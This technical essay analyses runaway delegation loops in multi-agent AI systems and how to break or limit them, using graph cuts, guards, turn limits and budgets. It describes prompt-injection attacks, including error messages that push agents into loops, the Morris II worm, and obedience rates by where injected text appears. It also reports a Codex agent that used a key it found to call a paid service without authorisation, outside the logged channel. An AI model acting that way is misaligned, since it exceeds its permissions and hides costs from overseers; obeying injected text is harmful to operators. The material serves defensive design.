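*GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a runaway loop from July 2026. The user found about 25,660 model calls in the local logs for less than a day's work, but no completed images. One session had started 76 times in about 29 hours. The user often ran sub-agents, but blamed the Codex desktop program, which seemed to keep restarting sessions and shortening their histories. If that diagnosis is right, the loop ran in the software around the agents, and cutting edges between agents would not have stopped it.

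Some loops of this type are part of the design. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines a "goal mode" that starts the model again 0.03 seconds after each turn. If the agent is waiting for something, it keeps checking, and each check can reread hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the firm's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. In a much simpler case, a Semafor journalist was billed just under $500 after a single agent kept reviewing the same data while nobody was watching.

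An attacker can keep an agent in such a loop through a service that isn't an agent. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested coding agents that used a service controlled by an attacker. The service returned error messages with hidden instructions that led the agents to debug and check their work repeatedly. Overall, the agents used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as they needed for the same task without the attack. The loop ran between an agent and a service, so a graph that lists only agents would not include it.

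Agents that can run code can also make calls that nobody listed. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes splitting a job among ten Codex sessions in July 2026. One session reached its subscription limit and wrote scripts that called a paid service directly, using a key it had found in the project's files. The scripts made 1,917 requests in a day and cost about $453. Codex's request log included none of them because separate processes had made them. This was unauthorised work and not a loop, but an agent could start other agents in the same way. An operator would need to control what agents can run and which keys they can read, as well as the official list of delegations, to enforce a cut.

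### Loops through shared files and web pages

Agents can also influence one another without a direct call. Suppose the operator has removed Tester → Coder from the software team, but the Tester still writes failure reports to a shared folder. If the Coder checks the folder every half hour and starts a job for each new report, the same loop continues more slowly. Flux's scheduled check for messages from Ash could have kept their exchange going in a similar way.

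An operator can add such loops to the graph by giving each shared folder, database or message queue its own vertex. An agent that writes to the store gets an edge to it, and the store gets an edge to any agent that starts work when new content appears. If an agent only reads a file because another job requires it, the store gets no edge to that agent, since the file didn't start the work. The team's missing cycle becomes Coder → Tester → folder → Coder, and removing the automatic check would break the cycle.

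A shared task list can add many cycles. If ten agents all write to the list and all start work when it changes, each forms its own two-edge cycle with it. These cycles share no edges, so breaking them all means removing at least ten edges. Each agent would have to stop either adding tasks or picking them up automatically.

The method also requires a list of everyone who reads and writes each store, which nobody has for public web pages. In *SOK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a "viral agent loop" in which one agent reads malicious text and, as a result, writes it somewhere that another agent later reads. That agent may then do the same. Their main example is Morris II, an experimental worm that tricks email agents into forwarding its instructions. The worm relies only on the agents' permission to send messages, not on a flaw in their code.

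Despite its name, a viral agent loop doesn't need a cycle, because the text could pass through a thousand agents without visiting any of them twice. Whether it spreads depends on how many new agents each affected agent passes it to. If each affects more than one other on average, the text can keep spreading until there are no new agents to reach. The expected-calls matrix also describes this spread if its entries count newly affected agents instead of calls.

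Yang and colleagues give no estimate of how often this happens outside experiments. Fu and colleagues offer some evidence both that it can happen and that text in a file is less dangerous than a direct reply. In one of their demonstrations, a compromised agent left malicious text in the project, where it later influenced a newly started agent. But they also placed identical malicious text in three different places and measured how often agents obeyed it:

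| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| in an existing debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| in a log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| in an error message caused by its own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

These tests covered only three harmful actions and two models, and both models' makers have since released newer ones. Even the 2.2% rate could matter on a public page that thousands of agents read.

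To stop such text from spreading, Yang and colleagues propose marking everything from outside as untrusted and tracking it through the agent's reasoning. If the agent then tries to send an email or change shared code based on that text, the system blocks the action until somebody approves it or the text has been cleaned. They acknowledge that a model can paraphrase the text and lose the mark.

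## What does cutting a delegation edge cost?

Breaking every cycle in the six-agent software team requires removing at least three edges, and every three-edge solution includes Coder → Reviewer. The Reviewer gets work only through that edge, and the Deployer gets work only from the Reviewer, so the team writes code that it never reviews or releases. The least harmful solution also removes Researcher → Planner and Tester → Coder, which still lets the Planner reach the Researcher, Coder and Tester. The most harmful one instead removes Planner → Researcher and Coder → Tester, so the Planner can reach only the Coder.

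Removing the four edges that send work back (Researcher → Planner, Tester → Coder, Reviewer → Coder and Deployer → Planner) does less harm, because the Planner can still reach all five other agents. The smallest feedback arc set is therefore not always the least damaging.

Counting the pairs of agents that are still connected would hide this. Before any cut, each of the six agents can reach the other five, giving 30 ordered pairs. The four-edge cut preserves 9 of these pairs and the mildest three-edge cut preserves 13. But 9 of those 13 start at the Reviewer or the Deployer, which no longer receive work. It is more useful to check which agents the entry agent can still reach.

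### Keeping every agent reachable

An operator can always break every cycle without cutting off any agent. One way is to search from the entry agent and keep only the edge by which the search first reaches each agent. The kept edges form a tree that connects the entry agent to every agent it could reach before. They contain no cycle, because each one leads from an agent found earlier to an agent found later. The other edges are therefore a feedback arc set that the operator can remove without cutting off any agent.

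This set is usually larger than necessary, but the operator can make it minimal by returning the unneeded edges to the graph. Returning an edge never makes an agent unreachable, so every agent stays in use. If work can enter at several agents, the same argument applies after adding an imaginary entry vertex with an edge to each of them.

In the software team, the tree consists of Planner → Researcher, Planner → Coder, Coder → Tester, Coder → Reviewer and Reviewer → Deployer. No other tree is possible, because the Researcher, Tester, Reviewer and Deployer have one incoming edge each, and work can't first reach the Coder through the Tester or Reviewer, which both get their work from the Coder. Each of the four remaining edges closes a cycle with the tree, so the four-edge cut is the only feedback arc set that keeps all six agents reachable, whatever weights the operator chooses.

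Keeping every agent reachable can require many more cuts than breaking the cycles alone. In the earlier example, agent A calls only B, B calls a hundred specialists, and each specialist can call A. Removing A → B breaks every cycle but leaves every agent except A idle. Keeping all the agents in use means removing the hundred edges back to A instead.

The entry agent also loses every incoming edge, because it can reach all the other agents, so any edge back to it would close a cycle. If the entry agent is a coordinator that exchanges work with several workers, the workers could no longer start new jobs with it.

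### Weighing the edges

Weights let the calculation account for what each edge does. The weights below are invented, on a scale where 10 means the team can hardly work without the edge.

| Delegation edge | Weight | In the four-edge cut | In the mildest three-edge cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner → Coder | 10 | | |
| Coder → Reviewer | 10 | | yes |
| Reviewer → Deployer | 9 | | |
| Planner → Researcher | 8 | | |
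| Coder → Tester | 6 | | |
| Reviewer → Coder | 5 | yes | |
| Tester → Coder | 4 | yes | yes |
| Researcher → Planner | 2 | yes | yes |
| Deployer → Planner | 1 | yes | |
| Total removed | | 12 | 16 |

The four-edge cut is now the minimum-weight feedback arc set, as a lower bound from the cycles confirms. It removes 12 of the 55 points of weight.

The four-edge cut has the lowest total weight whenever the following comparisons hold. Researcher → Planner must weigh less than Planner → Researcher, and Tester → Coder less than Coder → Tester. Deployer → Planner must weigh less than both Planner → Coder and Reviewer → Deployer, since removing any of these three edges breaks the long cycle. Reviewer → Coder and Deployer → Planner together must weigh less than Coder → Reviewer. An operator who is sure of these comparisons doesn't need to know whether Planner → Coder should weigh 10 or 30.

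### Measuring what an edge is worth

Weighting each edge by how often agents use it is easy, but it undervalues corrections. A Reviewer might send back only one job in fifty, and that job might be the one with a security flaw.

A better measure of an edge's value is how much worse the team does without it. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for the links that carry messages between agents. They ran a team on a task, then ran it again with one link blocked and everything else the same. If Q(G) is the team's score with graph G, the value of edge e is Q(G) − Q(G without e). They also ran each version five times to see whether blocking the link made the answers less consistent.

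To measure what a delegation link contributes, the team must be tested with and without it on the same budget of model calls and information. Otherwise, the link might look valuable only because the team with it made more attempts. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, call a part of a team "load-bearing" only if removing it reliably lowers performance under these equal budgets.

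Measuring an edge's effect accurately takes many runs. To detect a fall of six percentage points from a success rate of 70%, an operator would need roughly a thousand runs with the edge and a thousand without it. Testing nine edges would take about 10,000 runs. Pairing the runs reduces the number. *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a job up to the point where one agent hands work to another, then continued it twice, once unchanged and once with the handoff repaired. The shared beginning removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. However, the measurements for one model did not carry over to another, so an operator might have to repeat them after changing models.

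### Experiments that removed feedback

Published experiments show roughly how much return edges help. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) built a team with a Planner, a Developer and a Tester that works in rounds, and tested it with GPT-5.5 on 45 tasks that each required a complete computer game. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) presents HERMES, in which separate agents maintain separate parts of a code base. One experiment removed the feedback that traces a failure to the part responsible. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes a system that ports software packages and normally alternates between testing and repair until it finds nothing more to fix. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes a team that rewrites old business software and includes a Validator that sends back corrections.

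| System and task | What the researchers removed | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness-of-Harness, building games | the Tester's report to the Planner | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Harness-of-Harness, building games | the second and third rounds | 71.5 | 59.7 |
| HERMES, fixing individual bugs | diagnosis of failures | 97.0 | 92.6 |
| HERMES, migrating whole code bases | diagnosis of failures | 31.0 | 20.0 |
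| Porting software packages | all repair rounds after the first | 87.7 | 79.2 |
| AgentModernize, rewriting old software | the Validator's corrections | 23.0 | 23.8 |

A return edge can carry test results back to the Planner and start another round, and the first two rows separate these effects. In the first, the team still completed three rounds, but the Planner didn't see the test results. The team used 11% fewer tokens and did worse on all 45 tasks. In the second, work stopped after one round, which used about a third of the tokens and lost nearly twice as many points. Cutting a delegation edge from a Tester to a Planner would be more like the second case, because that edge starts another round.

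The loss may be smaller if agents wait for the results of the work they delegate. In the software team, cutting Tester → Coder stops the Tester from starting a new coding job, but the Coder that called the Tester still receives the failing test as a result. The Deployer can also report a failed release to the Reviewer, and the report can reach the Coder and then the Planner if each agent passes it on. Each edge in the four-edge cut leads to an agent already waiting for a result further up the chain. If agents hand work over and finish without waiting, corrections can't return this way.

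Feedback can also do harm, as the last row suggests. The average scores with and without the Validator are almost equal, but its effect varied widely among the eight pieces of software. Corrections raised the score from 0 to between 25% and 53% on three of them, where the first version had a small mistake such as a wrong constant. On another, the score fell from 76% to 12% because the corrections introduced new faults. Giving the edge a weight of about zero, based on the average, would therefore be misleading. The team might do better to keep the edge and go back to the best earlier version when a correction makes things worse, as *AgentModernize* proposes.

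In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did the opposite and added a cycle to ChatDev, a team of agents that the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes as a one-way sequence from design through coding to testing. They let work go back and capped the number of repetitions. Success on a set of programming projects rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, while success on HumanEval, a set of short exercises, rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%. A similar redesign of another system, AG2, made no significant difference with GPT-4. The models they used are now old, and newer ones may need fewer corrections.

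The rules for using a link can matter as much as the link itself. Yang, Thakur and colleagues studied a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer that solved mathematics problems together. An outside evaluator could check an answer and give a hint, but only after the Reviewer approved the answer. Cautious Reviewers often withheld approval, so the team missed chances to learn that it was wrong. When the researchers made one team submit an answer in every cycle, without changing its agents, links or role instructions, the share of failed first answers that it later corrected rose from 20% to 61%. A test that scored only first answers would not have shown this effect. However, the evaluator knew the correct answers, which is rarely possible in real work.

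Task scores can also fail to measure what a safety check is meant to prevent. *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026) found that removing the review stage raised the number of times the system wrongly reported a missing part from 3 to 10 over 50 requests. The researchers saw this because they counted that error. If a benchmark checks only whether software works, a Reviewer that blocks insecure code may seem to contribute nothing, and its edges will get weights that are far too low.

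### Pruning messages between agents

Research on pruning messages suggests that teams of agents often have links they don't need. Li and colleagues first removed a random 5% to 80% of the links in teams that an automatic designer had produced. Most of these cuts lowered accuracy, but a few left it unchanged or improved it. They then trained a program to choose which links to cut, based on measurements of individual links. Across four team designers and six benchmarks, the chosen cuts saved 20% to 26% of tokens, and average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points, though it fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of designer and benchmark.

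One of the four designers, AgentPrune from *Cut the Crap*, already removes links. It lets the agents talk for a few rounds while it learns which messages help, then prunes once for the remaining rounds. The trained program still saved another 25% of tokens on AgentPrune's teams, so the first pruning had left a good deal of redundancy.

These savings are weak evidence of what cutting return edges in a delegation graph would save. The links carry messages within a round, and designers usually keep the graph for a single round acyclic, a choice that *MOC* describes as common. The experiments also used Qwen3-8B, a small model. Li and colleagues warn that token use may not fall steadily as links are removed, because removing a link changes what later agents read and write. That warning probably applies to delegation too.

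### What added-up weights leave out

A minimum feedback arc set minimises a sum of edge weights, so it treats the loss from each cut as independent of the other cuts. This can go wrong in the software team. Suppose the operator decides that the Reviewer's corrections are vital and raises the weight of Reviewer → Coder from 5 to 10. The total weight of the four-edge cut rises to 17, while that of the three-edge cut stays at 16. The three-edge cut is therefore chosen, and it removes Coder → Reviewer, so raising the weight to protect the Reviewer's corrections stops review altogether.

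The sum is wrong because Reviewer → Coder is useless when the Reviewer has no work. With the original weights, the three-edge cut loses 31 points, 16 from the edges it removes and 15 from edges that work can no longer reach. An operator who measured each edge by removing it would avoid this particular mistake, since a test without Coder → Reviewer would also show the loss of the Deployer.

Measuring edges one at a time also understates the effect of cutting two edges that do similar jobs. Suppose testing and review each catch 80% of faults, independently. With both, 4% of faults escape. Without one of them, 20% escape, an increase of 16 percentage points. Without either, every fault escapes, an increase of 96 points, which is three times the sum of the two separate increases. The four-edge cut removes both of the edges that send faults back to the Coder, so an operator should test removing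 that pair together.

One can extend the formula with a correction p(e, f) for each pair of edges, which applies only when both are cut:

cost = sum of w(e) over the removed edges + sum of p(e, f) over the removed pairs.

The correction is positive when one edge can replace the other and negative when one is useless without the other. An integer program can include this correction by adding a variable for each pair. Nine edges have 36 pairs, but 60 edges have 1,770, which is too many to measure. The formula also misses effects that involve three or more edges.

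*Agents that Matter* (2026) ranks the agents in a team by the effect of leaving each one out. Removing the top-ranked agent raised the success rate in 83% of the settings, by 6.4 points on average. But removing more agents eventually lowered the success rate in every setting, so a successful first cut is weak evidence that the next will help.

A cut can also do more harm in the middle of a run, because it can waste work that is already under way. Yan and colleagues made one version of their team start each round with an empty folder, although the Planner still had the earlier test results. The score fell from 71.5 to 63.7, and token use rose by 32% because the team kept rebuilding the same things. An edge weight that is right between runs may be much too low when a job is nearly finished.

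Agents may also get around a cut, for example through a shared folder. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) points out that if agents share an environment, each may see everything even with few direct links. Such a route makes the cut less harmful than its weight suggests, but it may also restore the loop the operator wanted to break.

The same edge can help much more on one task than on another. Diagnosis feedback in HERMES added 4.4 points on individual bugs and 11 points on whole code bases. Yan and colleagues found that the second and third rounds added 11.8 points when GPT-5.5 built games but only 1.1 when it had to reconstruct a program from its behaviour. Whether links protect a team or endanger it can also depend on the task. According to the survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), when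 one agent was an attacker, chains of agents did better on factual questions, while fully connected teams did better on mathematics.

A permanent cut fixes the team's structure for every task, and *MANTA* (2026) gives some idea of how much that can hurt performance. Its system plans a new arrangement of agents for each task and can change it during the run. It succeeded on 71.7% of 120 tasks, but with a fixed coordinator and workers, success fell to 57.5% and token use rose by 12%. The experiment replaced the whole arrangement instead of removing a few edges, so most cuts should do less harm. Still, an operator whose jobs vary widely could compute a separate cut for each type of job.

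### Cutting as a switch to a fallback

An agent that loses a delegation edge can often do something else. If the Deployer can't call the Planner after a failed release, it might report the failure to a person. Cutting the edge then loses only the difference in value between a new plan and a report, so a good edge weight measures how much worse the fallback is.

Research on voting has made this idea precise. In liquid democracy, a voter can vote directly or pass the vote to somebody else, who can pass it on again. If the delegations form a cycle, nobody in the cycle casts a vote. *Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations* (Colley, Grandi and Novaro, 2021) lets each voter list several delegations in order of preference, ending with a direct vote. Using a voter's first choice costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on. One of the paper's procedures, MinSum, breaks all the cycles at the lowest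 total cost.

One of their examples has five voters. A votes yes and E votes no, while B copies C, C copies D, and D copies B. B's second choice is to copy A, and the second choice of both C and D is to copy E. Moving any one of the three to a second choice breaks the cycle at a total cost of 6, but the result depends on which one moves. All three vote yes if B switches, and no if C or D does.

Minimising the total can also put most of the burden on one participant. In another example with 26 voters, MinSum gives one voter a fourth choice and everyone else a first choice, for a total of 29. MinMax instead makes the worst individual outcome as mild as possible, so nobody gets worse than a second choice, but the total can rise to 51 or 52. An operator faces the same choice between keeping total disruption low and protecting each agent from severe disruption.

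Fallbacks can make the computation much easier. If every voter copies only one person at a time, Edmonds' algorithm quickly finds an optimal solution. It builds a tree in which each voter uses exactly one option, and its running time grows roughly with the number of voters times the number of options. If a vote can depend on several other people at once, the problem is NP-hard. Colley and colleagues prove this by translating the feedback vertex set problem into it, where a voter who switches to a direct vote corresponds to a removed vertex.

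The easy case would apply if each agent needed only one helper, could use any helper on its list, and had a last resort that needs no other agent, such as asking a person. The operator could then choose a helper for each agent without creating a loop, even with thousands of agents. The software team doesn't fit this case because the Planner and the Coder each need two different helpers.

The best fallback delegate may also make the chain longer. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) finds an inherent trade-off between short chains and highly ranked delegates. When AI agents delegate, each extra step adds cost and another chance to lose information.

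### Edges that nobody may cut

Some edges may be too important to remove, and an operator can protect them by excluding them from the candidates for removal. A feedback arc set that avoids all the protected edges exists exactly when those edges contain no cycle, since removing every other edge would then leave no cycles.

Reachability is also easy to add to the integer program. In a graph without cycles, the entry agent can reach every other agent if each of them keeps at least one incoming edge. A path traced backward along incoming edges can't repeat an agent, so it must end at one with no incoming edges, which can only be the entry agent. For n agents, this adds only n − 1 conditions. Finding the minimum-weight set of edges to cut is still NP-hard in general, because the entry agent might have a direct edge to every other agent, in which case the new conditions make no difference.

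The two requirements can conflict even when each is possible alone. The operator can check for a conflict quickly by listing the agents in order, starting with the entry agent. At each step, the operator adds an agent that can receive work from one already in the list, as long as all the protected edges into it also come from agents in the list. If every agent can be added and no protected edge leads back to the entry agent, removing the edges that point backward in the list satisfies every condition. If the process gets stuck before every agent is added, no cut can satisfy them all.

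In the software team, the four-edge cut is the only one that keeps every agent reachable, so protecting any of its four edges leaves no solution. For example, if the operator protects Reviewer → Coder, breaking the cycle means removing Coder → Reviewer, which cuts off the Reviewer.

Adding a Planner → Reviewer edge can solve this. The operator could then keep Reviewer → Coder, remove Coder → Reviewer and still use all six agents. The Planner would have to collect finished code from the Coder and pass it to the Reviewer, which would give the Planner more work and more control.

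The operator can also break only the dangerous cycles. The one cycle through the Deployer can affect a live service, and removing Deployer → Planner breaks it at a cost of 1 instead of 12. The Deployer can then appear only once in any chain of calls, but the Coder and Reviewer can still repeat their work before a release. Fast algorithms can solve this problem for a single agent by finding the minimum-cost set of edges that separates the agent's outgoing side from its incoming side. If every agent counts as dangerous, the problem becomes the original NP-hard one.

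Cutting extra edges doesn't help if the protected edges form a cycle by themselves. Suppose company rules require the Coder to send all new code to the Reviewer, and the Reviewer to send rejected code back as a new job. Cutting any feedback arc set then breaks at least one of these rules, so the operator has to either change a rule or keep the cycle and guard it.

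## Can a loop be limited instead of cut?

A guard is a counter, a budget or an approval step on a delegation edge. It limits how often agents use the edge without removing it, so the Reviewer can still send code back to the Coder, but only a certain number of times. If the guarded edges form a feedback arc set, every loop contains at least one guarded edge. The algorithms that choose which edges to cut can therefore also choose where to put guards.

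### The longest chain with guards

Suppose a team has n agents and F guarded edges, and a chain of delegations can use each guarded edge at most k times. The chain then contains at most kF guarded delegations, which divide it into at most kF + 1 stretches. Within a stretch, agents use only unguarded edges. Those edges contain no cycle, so no agent appears twice in a stretch, and a stretch has at most n invocations. The whole chain therefore has at most

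n(kF + 1)

invocations. If the limits differ from edge to edge, their sum replaces kF.

Suppose the software team's operator guards the four edges that send work back (Researcher → Planner, Tester → Coder, Reviewer → Coder and Deployer → Planner) and allows three uses of each. With n = 6, F = 4 and k = 3, a chain has at most 6 × 13 = 78 invocations.

The true maximum is lower, at 34 invocations. The longest path along unguarded edges has four invocations, not six, which alone reduces the limit to 52. Many stretches are even shorter because they start at the Coder or end at the Researcher. In the longest possible chain, each of the three pairs (Planner and Researcher, Coder and Tester, Coder and Reviewer) sends work back three times, and three releases fail before a fourth.

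Limiting a loop usually affects fewer jobs than cutting it. If the Reviewer has a 30% chance of rejecting each version, independently of the others, cutting Reviewer → Coder affects 30% of jobs. A limit of three returns affects only the jobs where the first four versions are all rejected, which is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

Guards also make the three-edge minimum set usable. Cutting Coder → Reviewer stops all review, but a guard there leaves every agent reachable. If each edge in that set can be used three times, the longest chain falls from 34 invocations to 27. The drawback is that when the guard on Coder → Reviewer runs out, the Coder may be left with a new version that nobody can review, whereas a guard on Reviewer → Coder runs out just after the latest version has been reviewed. An operator should therefore weight each edge by the harm of stopping there, and those weights may differ from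 the ones for cutting.

Guarding more edges than necessary is also safe. If each of the nine edges could be used three times, the longest chain would have 25 invocations. But ordinary forward work would also use up the allowances, and the operator would have to maintain nine guards.

### Counting per chain or per run

Limiting the length of a chain does not limit the number of chains. Suppose each invocation in the software team makes one call to every agent it is still allowed to call. If each chain keeps its own count, two branches can both use the allowance that was left when they split. The four guards then permit 717,822 invocations, even though no chain has more than 34.

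The total is far smaller if the whole run shares one count for each guarded edge. The four edges can then start at most 12 extra jobs. Six of those jobs start at the Planner and lead to six invocations each, and the other six start at the Coder and lead to four each. Adding the six invocations from the original request gives a total of at most 66. The shared count needs a central record that every agent's calls update, while a count for one chain can travel with the request.

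### Circuits and chemical plants

Engineers have long used feedback arc sets to control loops that they want to keep. A circuit may feed a signal back to an earlier component. If the designers put clocked gates on the edges of a feedback arc set, any signal going round a loop has to wait at a gate for the next clock tick. The circuit still runs indefinitely, as it should. A guard that only made agents wait between calls would likewise slow a runaway loop without stopping it. To stop the loop, the guard has to limit the number of calls.

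Chemical engineers use "tearing" to calculate flows in a plant that recycles material, where the flow into the reactor and the flow back from it depend on each other. They treat the recycle pipe as cut in the calculation, but it stays in place in the plant. They guess the recycled flow, calculate the rest of the plant in order, and use the result as the next guess. Suppose a reactor receives 100 kg of fresh material an hour, and 40% of everything that enters it comes back. Starting from a guess of zero, the calculated return flow is 40 kg an hour, then 56, then 62.4, and it approaches 66.7.

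A review loop is similar because each draft serves as the guess for the next. But the drafts may never converge, so an agent loop needs a maximum number of rounds as well as a test for when the work is good enough.

### Turn and recursion limits in agent frameworks

Many frameworks limit a run, but they count different things. OpenAI's *Running agents* documents the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit in which one agent can hand control to another. The SDK keeps calling the current agent's model until it gives a final answer, running any tools the model calls and switching to the new agent after a handoff. If the run exceeds its maximum number of turns, the SDK raises an error. Two agents that keep handing work to each other share this limit, so it stops their loop. Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of the interface for version 0.6.0, from late 2025, gives a default of ten turns.

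A limit of ten turns would be tight for the software team. If each agent takes one turn to use a tool and another to hand over, the path from the Planner through the Coder and Reviewer to the Deployer takes eight turns. A single correction adds four more, so the run would fail even though nothing had gone wrong.

The limit may also miss a loop if agents call one another as tools instead of handing over control. If each call starts a new run with its own ten turns, the Coder can call the Tester, which calls the Coder, and so on, with every run still on its first turn. Hou and colleagues found similar gaps in open-source projects, where the limit often did not cover the path that repeated.

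LangGraph limits the number of super-steps, which are rounds in which every step that is ready runs in parallel. The documentation by LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, gives a default of 25 for the JavaScript version, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the same default for its core Python library. Because parallel work counts only once, the limit is a poor guide to cost. LangGraph's Send feature can start a separate worker for each item in a list, and a thousand workers still use only one super-step.

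Limits on super-steps confuse users. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that succeeded under a limit of 50. Another user worked out from the source code that the run had taken only about 33 to 35 super-steps, because the agent made many tool calls in parallel. A limit of 50 allows about 25 model calls, since each call takes one super-step and the tools that follow take another. But only 16 model calls fit if a programmer adds one piece of code that runs before every model call and another that runs at the start. The reply therefore recommended separate limits on model calls and tool calls, with a super-step limit of five to ten times the expected worst case as a last resort.

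A run that reaches its limit can also lose useful work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's toolkit could not retrieve the last tool result after hitting the turn limit, and trying again raised the same error. The toolkit lets programmers supply a fallback answer for this case. LangGraph users can save the state after each super-step and resume the run with a higher limit. This helps with long jobs, but if a program always resumes automatically, the limit no longer keeps a loop from running forever.

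The limit that takes effect can also differ from the one configured. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports setting a limit of 100 that worked on a local machine, but the deployed version still stopped at 25. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a setting that ignores any limit below 25, so a limit of ten would have no effect. A limit is worth testing with a deliberate loop before an operator relies on it.

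LangChain's troubleshooting advice is that a graph that reaches the limit unexpectedly probably contains a cycle, but a complex graph may reach it in normal use. For complex graphs, LangChain shows how to raise the limit to 1,000. If the cause is actually a loop, the higher limit allows it to run forty times as long before it stops.

### Hop counts and depth limits

A hop count is a number that travels with a request and drops by one at each delegation. At zero, the system refuses to delegate further. If the count starts at h, no chain can have more than h delegations, whatever the graph looks like. The surrounding software must keep the count, because an agent that writes its own could make a mistake or follow an attacker's instruction to reset it. The count also has to follow work that passes through a shared folder or a task list. Otherwise each new file or task starts a new chain with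 the count back at h.

Software outside AI uses the same method. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a limit on how many times in a row workflows on its app-building platform can schedule themselves or one another. The limit does not stop one workflow from scheduling a thousand others directly, because each of those has a depth of one.

Agents that start copies of themselves have the same problem. Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, built a system where an agent writes a script that starts sub-agents, each with the same tools and the same ability to start more. The default depth limit is three, but there is no cap on the number of sub-agents at each level. The script also avoids the model provider's limit on how many tools a model can call at once. In one example, an agent starts a sub-agent for each of a document's 1,772 entries. If every sub-agent mistakenly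 did the same, the third level would contain about 5.6 billion of them. Nothing like this happened in their tests, but they did not measure exact token use, so the tests provide little evidence of how token use grows.

Nous Research's *Delegation patterns* describes a stricter default for its Hermes Agent: sub-agents cannot delegate unless the operator turns on nested delegation. A batch can run up to ten sub-agents at once by default, and the operator can raise that number with no maximum.

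In the software team, if every invocation calls each of its contacts once, successive levels contain 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 invocations, each the sum of the previous two. A limit of three delegations allows 11 invocations and is just enough to reach the Deployer. The Reviewer can also return code to the Coder within this limit, but nobody can then test or review the correction. Three reviewed corrections followed by a release take nine delegations, and a limit of nine allows 231 invocations. With a limit of 25, the total could reach 514,227.

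A depth limit counts all delegations equally, so a team with a long forward path needs a high limit even if it should never repeat anything. Guards on the return edges avoid this problem because forward delegations do not count toward their limits.

### Checking a request's ancestors

A request can also carry a list of the agents that have already handled it. If the system blocks calls to agents on the list, no agent appears twice in a chain, so a chain has at most n invocations. This check would have stopped the circular delegation in Malla and Siby's attack.

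Charlie Labs records the necessary information in its own agent system. Every delegated task has its own identifier and also stores the identifiers of the task that created it and of the original request. The software can follow these links upwards and consider the state of earlier tasks when deciding whether to stop a task.

For work that enters at the Planner, the ancestry check allows the same six invocations as the four-edge cut. The check is more flexible when work enters elsewhere, because it blocks an edge only in chains where using it would repeat an agent. If a user starts with the Reviewer, the Reviewer can ask the Coder for changes, and a failed release can still lead to a new plan. The four-edge cut would prevent both.

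The flexibility can lead to many more invocations in a densely connected team. If ten agents can all call one another, and each calls everyone not yet in its chain, the check permits 986,410 invocations from one request. Cutting a minimum feedback arc set would leave the agents in a fixed order, with at most 512 invocations from one request if each agent calls every later one once.

A strict check also blocks legitimate corrections. The system could allow each agent three appearances instead of one, which would limit a chain in the software team to 18 invocations. Or it could refuse a call only when both the agent and the task match an earlier one. Exact matching can easily miss a repeated task, though, because a model often rewrites a task slightly when passing it on.

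### Dividing a budget

The original request can carry a budget of B invocations. Each invocation uses one unit and divides some or all of the rest among the agents it calls. No step adds units, so the run has at most B invocations, however many cycles the graph has or calls each agent makes. Neither cutting every cycle nor limiting depth gives such a guarantee.

The budget is hard to divide because no one knows in advance where the work will be. If the Planner has 64 units, uses one and divides the rest equally, the Researcher and the Coder get 31 each. The Tester and the Reviewer then get 15 each, and a returned coding job gets seven, which is enough to review one correction. If the Reviewer rejects that correction, the next coding job gets one unit and cannot call anyone. Meanwhile, the Researcher may still have 30 units that it doesn't need.

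A shared pool avoids this waste, because agents draw units only when they make a call. But a runaway branch can use up the pool before other branches finish. The software must also check the balance and deduct the cost in a single step. If a hundred agents each read a balance of one dollar and start a three-dollar call, the run overspends by $299. Reserving the highest possible cost before each call prevents this.

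Budgets that cover model and tool calls can also stop loops inside a single agent. In the $50,000 accident that Mandiant reported, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill to about $660, although it would not have undone any changes to the accounts.

### Requiring an agent to keep some work

*LCM* limits delegation by requiring a sub-agent to state what work it will hand over and what work it will keep before it can start another sub-agent. If it cannot name any work to keep, the system rejects the call and tells it to do the work directly. The paper argues that each level of delegation must therefore have strictly less to do, so the chain has to end even without a depth limit.

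A standard termination proof needs a quantity that falls with every call and cannot fall forever, such as a whole number that never goes below zero. The argument resembles such a proof but lacks that quantity. *LCM* has only two descriptions written by a model, and it gives no method for checking that the delegated work is smaller than the job the caller received.

Agents could loop even while answering honestly. Suppose the Coder keeps the job of merging the code once it is approved and asks the Reviewer to review it. The Reviewer keeps the job of giving a final verdict and asks the Coder for a fix. Each agent keeps some real work, yet the exchange can continue indefinitely.

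The rule also exempts the root agent, read-only agents that cannot start others, and any agent that starts several tasks in parallel. *LCM* justifies the last exemption on the grounds that parallel tasks do not form a chain. But if an agent working on a parallel task can split its own work in the same way, a chain can grow without triggering the rule. For example, an agent could pass on its entire job together with a trivial second task. Another tool, which starts an agent for each item in a list, can also call itself.

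The evidence for the rule is an evaluation in which no runaway delegation occurred. The evaluation tested questions about long documents and did not include a version of the system without the rule, so it cannot show that the rule prevented anything. The rule probably still helps, because a model that has to describe its own share may notice that it is about to delegate everything.

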